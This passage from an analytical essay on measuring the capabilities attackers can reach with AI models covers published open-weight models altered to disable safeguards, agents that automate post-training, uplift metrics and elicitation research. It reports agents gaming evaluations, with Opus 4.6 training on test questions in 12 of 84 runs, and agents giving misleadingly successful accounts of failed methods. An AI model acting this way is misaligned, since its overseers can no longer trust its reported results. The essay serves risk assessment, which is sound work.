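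Adding an attack's identification and exploitation scores together can hide how much easier the attack would become if instructions for it were published. Suppose one attack scores 20 for identification and 5 for exploitation, while another scores 5 and 20. Both total 25, but publishing instructions for both would make only the first easy for everyone, because most of the second attack's difficulty is in repeating it.

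If the first-time cost is F hours, the repeat cost is R hours and n people use the result, the average labor per user is:

*F/n + R*

With F = 60 and R = 2, one user needs 62 hours, but 100 users need an average of 2.6 hours each. Someone who starts after the work is published needs only R hours, plus the time to find what others have shared. R also depends on how finished the shared work is. The figures below are invented.

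| What someone has published | Novice's hours to pass a score of 40 | Novice's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| General tutorials only | 400 | 200 |
| A paper describing the method | 250 | 50 |
| Working code and cleaned data | 10 | 2 |
| The finished model | 1 | Almost none |

Publishing a finished model saves other people the labor and compute that went into it. The effect is largest where a novice could not have succeeded at all. In the original example, the novice can't pass a score of 60 in any number of hours, but would need about an hour if the team of ten published a model that does. A model that scores only 45 would not help the novice reach 60, and it would save the engineer little, since 840 of the engineer's 900 hours come after passing 40.

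Novices therefore depend on someone with the necessary skill publishing the result. Suppose 500 people could do the work, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing it and publishing the model within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

### Modified models that anyone can download

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. A novice who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can look for one of these instead of learning to fine-tune. They still have to find a suitable model, download it and get it running on their own computer or a rented one.

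The number of altered models doesn't show how many people use them. Casper and colleagues write that researchers often struggle to track where open-weight models spread and what people do with them. They put downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. Download counts for altered models would be a better guide to their use, although one person can download a model many times.

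Choosing among thousands of models also takes some work, because some may perform worse than the original and a novice may not notice. Disabling refusals gives access only to what the model could already do, so an attacker who wants a new capability needs a model trained for it. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

Some developers try to make open-weight models resistant to modification. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Such resistance increases the hours needed to remove the safeguards the first time but leaves the hours needed to repeat the removal almost unchanged. If it raised the engineer's 60 hours to 6,000, few individuals would do the work, but a group with the labor of a RAND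 level 3 operation still could, and could then publish the result.

Patching a closed model may make a published jailbreak useless and again raise the hours an attacker needs. Deleting an altered open-weight model from a website can make it harder to find, but people can keep using and sharing their copies.

### Ten hours and one graphics processor

If nobody has published the right model, an AI agent may be able to do the fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can do post-training without human help. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant.

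They paired four base models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, for 28 combinations. For each combination, an agent had ten hours, one H100 graphics processor and internet access. It received no starter code, training data or suggested method. The rules prohibited training on the test questions and submitting a different model. Another language model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

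The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. These averages give more weight to tests on which the developers' training adds fewer points.

| Test | Base models | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing correct commands for other software | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
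| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |

Agents beat the developers in three of the individual combinations of model and test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on writing software commands, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the developer's. On the science test, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33%, compared with 31% for Google's.

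Rank and colleagues caution that the developers were training general assistants, while the agents trained models for one test at a time. This makes the comparison unfair to the developers, but a narrow comparison is more relevant for estimating reach, because an attacker usually wants one capability and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

The overall gain is less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect that fixing this could bring scores to around 30%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, with no training, brought the base models to 18.1%. Ten hours of training by the best agent brought them only about five points higher than that.

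Extra time did not always help either. Agents reached 10% to 12% after one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten.

The ten hours are machine time, since nobody works on the model during the run. Rank and colleagues put the cost of the graphics processor at up to $30 per combination. Fees for Opus 4.6 were about $600 to $750 per run, or $21 to $27 per combination if a run covers all 28. The total of $51 to $57 would pay a human researcher for a little over 20 minutes at the $150 an hour that METR used. Someone still has to choose the goal, supply a test and start the agent.

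### Know-how as software

Engineers can also put their experience into tools for agents. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for post-training. Its tools guide the agent through planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. They build in an experienced engineer's habits, such as making a small trial run before a large one, looking at individual wrong answers and recording why each change was made.

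Yu and colleagues ran the same agents on PostTrainBench with and without the tools. Codex and OpenCode are scaffolds that let a model write and run programs.

| Agent | Without the tools | With the tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 | 3.73 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.45 |

In the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the tools almost matched GPT-5.4 without them, so other people's experience made up for nearly all of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model. GPT-5.4's gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the tests by Rank and colleagues. But all three agents improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the tools on Gemma-3-4B in both scaffolds.

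The tools also depended on one another. On one of the base models, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 without any tools and 32.6 with all of them. Removing only the training tools lowered the score to 20.2, and removing only the testing tools or only the planning and logging tools lowered it to about 24. An incomplete set could therefore be worse than none, so knowing which tools an attacker has may not be enough to predict the result.

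Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, went further and trained the skill into a model. They built 281 practice tasks from research papers and a public collection of tests, then had stronger models work on such tasks. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked well and improved the model it was training, and fine-tuned two smaller models on them. The larger one, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, compared with 27.8 for GPT-5.5 in the same tests.

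Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the tools by Yu and colleagues both before and after this training. Its low score at the start suggests that packaged experience is of limited use to an agent that can't apply it. After the training, it did this work about as well as GPT-5.5. People can run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their own computers, while GPT-5.5 is available only through OpenAI. This matters for misuse because a company can monitor its own service and refuse harmful requests, but can't do either for an agent running on someone else's computer.

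Scores from the three studies don't form a single trend. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2 in the tests by Rank and colleagues, 23.2 without tools in those by Yu and colleagues, and 26.2 with the tools in those by Gao and colleagues, but the studies used different graphics processors and settings. Gao and colleagues also used version 1.1 of the benchmark, in which a model that gets worse during training receives its original score. This rule would have raised some of the March scores because they were below those of the base models.

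Comparisons within one study are safer. In the tests by Rank and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about six months of Sonnet 4.5. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best agent score of 27.9%. Changing the scaffold alone could matter more than a new model, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode.

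### Routine fine-tuning and invention

The agents in PostTrainBench mostly did routine work. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training a model on examples of good answers, and spent their effort choosing data and adjusting settings. Companies now give agents such work too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a loosely specified prompt.

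Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organization Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

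GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. At the prices Rank and colleagues used, the 3,000 GPU-hours would cost each agent's sponsor $7,500 to $9,000, close to the full budget of a RAND level 2 attacker.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. They still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when given the text of the paper. Much of the work of doing something for the first time can therefore remain even after a description is published. Working code would have let the agents skip the step where they failed.

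The test covers only one method, and other results are more favorable to agents. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposed ideas, ran them and kept the best. Within ten rounds of search, it found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one, although its ideas tended to stop improving early. A forum post, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, compares models in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to a known solution, such as shortening the training, while Fable also added new ideas.

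More attempts alone don't seem to explain such differences. Prime Intellect, an AI company, compared agents on a similar contest for small language models. Fable and Opus 5 led whether the agents were given equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal limits on how much text they could write, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Attackers can often use published methods instead of inventing new ones, so an agent that is good only at routine fine-tuning could still save them many hours. It would save far fewer hours if no known method could bring out the capability they want.

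### Judgment and domain knowledge

Agents might reduce the labor that engineering takes without making people unnecessary, because someone has to decide what is worth trying and whether it worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this view in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had full internet access, six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional money for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

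The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half of its budget for model fees. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the authors, but the agent added caveats to the text instead of changing its approach.

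The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and research planning. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on such tasks. None met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

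Agents can even add to the work of judging results. In the Epoch AI test of new training methods, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method look better by luck, and their reports misleadingly suggested success. In PostTrainBench, the cheating check flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of its 84 runs for training on test questions or material derived from them. A model trained that way may score well without gaining the ability. An expert might notice this, but a novice who sees only the score would probably think the capability was within reach.

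The value of an agent is limited by the share of the work it can take over. Suppose the engineer spends 45 of the 60 hours on engineering and 15 on choosing examples and judging translations. If an agent does all the engineering and takes one hour to set up, the engineer needs 16 hours. Even an agent that needed no setup would leave 15 hours, a quarter of the original labor, unless it also helped choose examples or judge translations. If the agent's misleading reports add ten hours of checking, the total rises from 16 hours to 26.

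But people can share some of the judgment too. Once a linguist has written a good test of Kalamang translation, anyone can use it to compare models without knowing the language. The linguist has to write the test only once, and a computer can run it in a few minutes. Agents do best when they have such a test, as the results for software commands show. Judgment stays scarcest where nobody has published a reliable test, or where checking the answer requires physical work, such as growing cells in a laboratory.

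### Dating a labor budget

A labor budget should include a date and a list of the scaffolds, code, data, AI agents and modified models the attacker may use. Otherwise, "sixty hours for a machine-learning engineer" could mean an engineer who writes everything alone or one who supervises an agent. For a closed agent, the budget should also state whether the attacker has to get past the agent's own safeguards.

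The table below uses invented figures to describe the same Kalamang capability in three ways. The agent makes five ten-hour training runs, each with $25 in model fees. The totals are calculated at $150 per hour of work and $3 per GPU-hour.

| Date and allowed tools | Engineer's hours | GPU-hours | Model fees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, published papers and general software | 60 | 10 | $0 | $9,030 |
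| July, the same tools and an AI agent | 16 | 50 | $125 | $2,675 |
| December, the same tools and a published modified model | 1 | Almost none | $0 | About $150 |

Between January and July, the engineer's labor falls by 44 hours while the compute grows fivefold. A budget that listed only labor would show the drop in hours but not the added compute.

Large projects remain expensive even if agents do all the work. OpenRSI, a research community building harder tests for agents, lists a post-training task that takes 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the $2.50 to $3 per hour that Rank and colleagues assumed, each run would cost about $52,000 to $63,000, well above a RAND level 2 budget but affordable at level 3.

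For a fixed open-weight model, new tools can only lower the required hours, so developers who release one need to consider the tools attackers will have in later years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes such forecasts more difficult.

Testers could measure the effect of new tools by repeating one harmless task on the same model every six months, each time with a comparable engineer and the latest tools. In the invented example, the hours fall from 60 to 16 in the first six months. If the engineer still has to spend 15 of those 16 hours judging translations, a better agent could save at most one more hour. Another six months at the same rate of decline would bring the total to about four hours, but that would require a published test or a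 finished model.

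## When a skilled attacker succeeds, is the capability the model's?

With a large enough labor budget, the attacker may do most of the work, as the linguists in the invented Kalamang example would if they trained the model on their own translations. This suggests an objection to the definition of a reachable capability:

1. A model has a capability relative to a budget if some attacker within that budget can obtain it.
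2. A skilled attacker with enough time can train almost any learnable skill into a model, or supply the answers personally.
3. With a large labor budget, nearly every model therefore has nearly every capability, so the definition no longer tells models apart.

The second premise requires more than labor, because teaching a model a new skill also takes data and compute. If the budget limits those, the attacker may be unable to teach the skill no matter how long they work. The conclusion also applies only to yes-or-no answers, since the frontier h(s) still shows whether a model needs 60 hours or 9,000. But the objection has force if those hours mainly reflect the attacker's own skill.

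### Three harmless cases

Suppose a weak chess program suggests three moves each turn, and a grandmaster always picks the best one. Or suppose an engineer trains a model on a thousand worked answers to school mathematics problems, or an expert translator corrects a model's draft.

| Case | What the person added | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster and weak program | Nearly all the judgment about which move is good | A short list of moves |
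| Engineer and worked answers | A choice of examples and a training run | Reading, arithmetic and the ability to apply the examples to new problems |
| Translator and draft | The accuracy of the final text | A first version, which may save time |

The model will keep solving new problems after the engineer has trained it and left, but the grandmaster and the translator have to stay for their results to continue. A tester could therefore require attackers to finish their modifications before seeing the test questions. The grandmaster and the translator would then fail, as would anyone who writes the answer into the prompt.

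A test that follows this rule and forbids intervention would underestimate what a real attacker can achieve with the model, because a real attacker often has one particular job to do and can step in at any time. The rule also doesn't settle the engineer's case, since the thousand answers could have given the model knowledge it lacked.

### Subtracting what the person can do alone

Another reply is to measure what the same person achieves without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing the person alone, the AI alone and both together. If their scores are H, AI and HAI, then:

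*Uplift ratio U = HAI / H*

*Synergy ratio S = HAI / max(H, AI)*

An uplift ratio above 1 means the person does better with the model than without it. A synergy ratio above 1 means the two together do better than either alone. The scores below are invented.

| Case | Person alone | Model alone | Together | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster limited to the program's moves | 95 | 10 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
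| Engineer, using answers that someone else wrote | 20 | 5 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Translator correcting a draft | 90 | 30 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

The ratios correctly give the weak chess program no credit. They also give the translation model no credit, even though it may have cut the translator's work from eight hours to five. A test should therefore record time as well as scores.

If the person alone scores zero, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model makes a previously impossible task possible. But in a small trial, a zero may reflect bad luck. If none of 20 people succeed without the model, their true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). Three successes among 20 people with the model would then make U infinite, even though the model may have made little difference.

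Subtracting what the attacker could do alone also measures how much the model helps that attacker, rather than what the model can do. A fluent translator gets no uplift from a perfect translation program, but the program can still translate. And if an engineer who knows no Kalamang teaches the language to an almost blank model, all of the resulting ability counts as uplift, even though the model started with almost none.

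### Comparing with other models

Comparing the model with another one helps with the blank one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy research center CSIS, recommends asking what risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Suppose the engineer needs 60 hours to reach the Kalamang threshold with a new model and 66 with an older one that anyone can download. The engineer can get the capability from either model, and the new one saves six hours.

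However, the result depends on what else is available. If a competitor releases a better model, the model being tested will appear to add nothing, although it hasn't changed. Small additions can also accumulate over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

A developer could instead cap the attacker's budget below the cost of building an equivalent model, since an attacker who could build one wouldn't need the developer's. OpenAI did this when it assumed that its adversary couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. But "equivalent" could mean as good at everything or as good at one task. If the cap is based on matching a large language model at everything, an attacker can still afford to teach it many narrow skills. The developer would need a separate cap for every capability if the comparison is task by task, and some caps may be very low, as with chess, where small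 specialized programs play extremely well. Neither approach stops an attacker from supplying the answers personally, which takes almost no compute.

### Eliciting and teaching

The remaining reply is that the answer depends on how much information about the task the modification has to contain. If a small hint is enough, the model must already have had most of the skill, and the attacker elicited it. The attacker taught the model the skill if the modification has to contain a great deal of that information.

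Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise. Let C(T, δ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T. Let C(T, δ | θ) be the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model with parameters θ. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

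*I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)*

Nobody can compute these shortest lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs, each containing a compressed prompt, compressed training data or a set of new parameters, and measured their size. These sizes give an upper limit on C(T, δ | θ).

Some of the programs were tiny. The pretrained models scored at most 29.6% on school mathematics, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A program that small can't contain French, so the model must have learned it earlier. A model that has hardly seen Kalamang, by contrast, needs much of the grammar book and the example sentences. Most of the attacker's work in the invented example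 is therefore teaching the model the language, although the model contributes its ability to read a grammar written in English.

The same study provides evidence against the objection's second premise. The researchers applied their methods to an untrained version of Olmo3-7B, with the same structure but random parameters. Its best score in mathematics was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the two models don't have the same capabilities at this level of effort. An attacker could remove the difference by repeating the original training, but that takes terabytes of data and a great deal of compute.

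Donoway and colleagues explain how so little information can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of answer the user wants. If a model already has 1,000 equally likely interpretations of a task, choosing one takes only about 10 bits. Related experiments support this explanation. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in one example can unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap.

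These studies have to infer that the model already had the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt (2024) knew it did, because the researchers had hidden the skill behind a password themselves. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full skill, and training on one hidden skill could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. Fine-tuning may be less reliable when nobody can provide good demonstrations, such as when the model is better at the task than people are.

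Information is still an imperfect test of whose capability it is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, and their results form a continuum. The pretrained version of SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with about 6.2 gigabytes of changes, roughly the size of the model. Donoway and colleagues' measure of information also depends on the training method, so two engineers could get different values for the same model and data.

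Short interventions can also contain a lot of skill. If a grandmaster chooses among three chess moves each turn, each choice takes at most 1.6 bits, and the choices over a 40-move game total at most about 63 bits. That is far less than the mathematics program, even though the grandmaster did nearly all the thinking. The definition by Vergara-Browne and colleagues handles this case because it requires programs to be self-contained, so a program that plays new games would have to include whatever made the grandmaster's choices.

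The length of a program also doesn't include the work of finding it. A one-line prompt that took 1,000 hours to discover counts as a short program, and a huge dataset counts as a long one even if anyone can download it. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how many hours an attack takes, because a capability the attacker taught the model can do as much harm as one it already had.

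### Uplift as a function of skill

On the frontier h(s), a more skilled attacker can get at least as much out of the model as a less skilled one. Uplift doesn't have to increase with skill. It may be largest for people with intermediate skill, because novices may be unable to use the model's answers and experts may not need them.

The item response formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 4 and the model lowers it to 2 for everyone.

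| Person (skill, invented) | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (0) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Intermediate (3) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 | 2.7 |
| Expert (6) | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 | 1.1 |

The intermediate gains most in percentage points, the novice gains most as a ratio, and the odds of success rise 7.4-fold for all three. Studies can therefore disagree about who benefits most just because they use different measures. *Novice Uplift?* similarly notes that the roughly fourfold improvement in the 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks was a rise in novices' accuracy from 5% to 17%, which is still low.

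If the novice understands so little of the model's advice that the difficulty falls only to 3.5, the novice's success rate rises from 1.8% to 2.9%, a ratio of 1.6. The intermediate attacker then gains most on both measures.

Research on office work often finds the largest gains among the least skilled. *Who the Agent Rewards* summarizes two such studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that a chat assistant helped novice customer support agents resolve about 30% more issues per hour and did little for skilled ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants, and those below average in skill improved by 43% and the others by 17%. These results are evidence against the idea that people in the middle gain most, but the novices already worked in the job and could probably use much of the advice. The consultant study also compared only the lower and upper halves, so it couldn't show whether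 people in the middle gained most.

Other studies show that AI advice can hurt people who can't judge it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, gave small business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser. Revenues and profits rose by 15% among high performers but fell by almost 10% among owners who were already struggling, after following generic or misleading advice. Skilled people can also do worse with AI. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that, on a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with it and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence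 doesn't always support.

Data on coding with Claude fit the lower half of the proposed pattern. Anthropic found that sessions succeed more often when the user has more expertise in the subject, but that the difference between intermediate and expert users is modest. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports verified success rates of 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for everyone else. There was no comparison group without Claude, so these figures don't measure uplift. If experts would often have succeeded without Claude, their uplift could be smaller than that of intermediate users.

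Knowing one's own limits also seems to matter. In an experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from working with AI?* (2024), AI helped people of low ability more. Among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their own skill accurately more than those who didn't. People who knew their ability was low gained the most.

The evidence supports each half of the pattern in some settings, but the evidence for each half comes from different tasks and people. A direct test would need to compare novices, people with intermediate skill, and experts using the same model. Until someone runs that test, a developer can't assume that either the least or the most skilled attackers gain the most.

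### Harding and Sharadin's account

So far, the answer to whose capability it is has depended on measurement. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) answers with a definition instead. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

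A model can do X if there are background conditions, such as a way of prompting it, under which it reliably succeeds at X over many questions whenever it "tries" to do X. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, so this definition doesn't require the model to have intentions.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers "57", which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers "57", so it wasn't adding.

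This answers part of the objection. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't give the model the capability, because the model is only repeating what the user wrote. Under this account, the translation model also gets credit for its draft but not for the expert's corrections. However, the authors concede that their test is hard to apply to translation, where any change to the input may matter.

They count a fine-tuned model as a new model because they think fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in degree. A skill that an engineer teaches through fine-tuning therefore belongs to the new model. But if the fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the skill. They suggest that the compute needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit, but they don't set a threshold for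 "very little".

Their definition also sets no limit on how long the search for the right conditions can take. A capability that takes a thousand hours of prompting to bring out counts the same as one that appears at once. This suits their question of what the model can do at all, but an attacker with only fifty hours needs to know what is possible in that time.

### General and specific abilities

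Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific abilities, which depend on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racket and a ball. She lacks it when she is miles from any court without a racket, but she still has the general ability to serve.

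Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to a chatbot with a content filter that blocks every harmful answer. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but can't do so in that deployment. Someone who steals the parameters and runs the model without the filter restores its specific ability, much as giving the tennis player a racket restores theirs.

The comparison works less well when the attacker has to change the model. A prompt is usually more like handing the player a racket, which doesn't change her skill. Extensive fine-tuning is more like giving her months of lessons, which would teach her a new skill.

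The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities can differ if a novice runs one and an engineer runs the other.

### A property of the model or of the pair?

Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can write malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can write malware using the model. The second can be true when the first is false. They leave the second claim for separate work, but it is the more important one for misuse, and it describes the model and its user together. CSIS goes further, describing dangerous capabilities as arising from the relationship between the model's skills, the actor, the workflow and the environment.

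A reachable capability falls between the two claims. If a safe resists a skilled burglar with ordinary tools for 30 minutes, that is a fact about the safe, even though the description includes a burglar, because any equally skilled burglar would need about as long. In the same way, "an engineer can reach this capability in 60 hours" describes the model if "an engineer" refers to a type of engineer, whereas "Maria can reach it in 60 hours" describes Maria and the model together.

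But the 60 hours also depend on which tools are available, since a published modified model can cut the work to one hour without any change to the original model's parameters. A reachable capability is therefore more like a wide ability, which depends on both the model and the available tools, than a narrow one, which depends on the model alone.

How much credit the model deserves can also depend on how often the attacker uses it. Suppose the team of ten spends 40 hours getting the model to translate Kalamang, and the team's linguists could have translated the first document in 45 hours without it. The model saved only five hours on that document, and most of the skill was the team's. Each further document of the same length would take the linguists another 45 hours, while the model could produce a rough translation in minutes.
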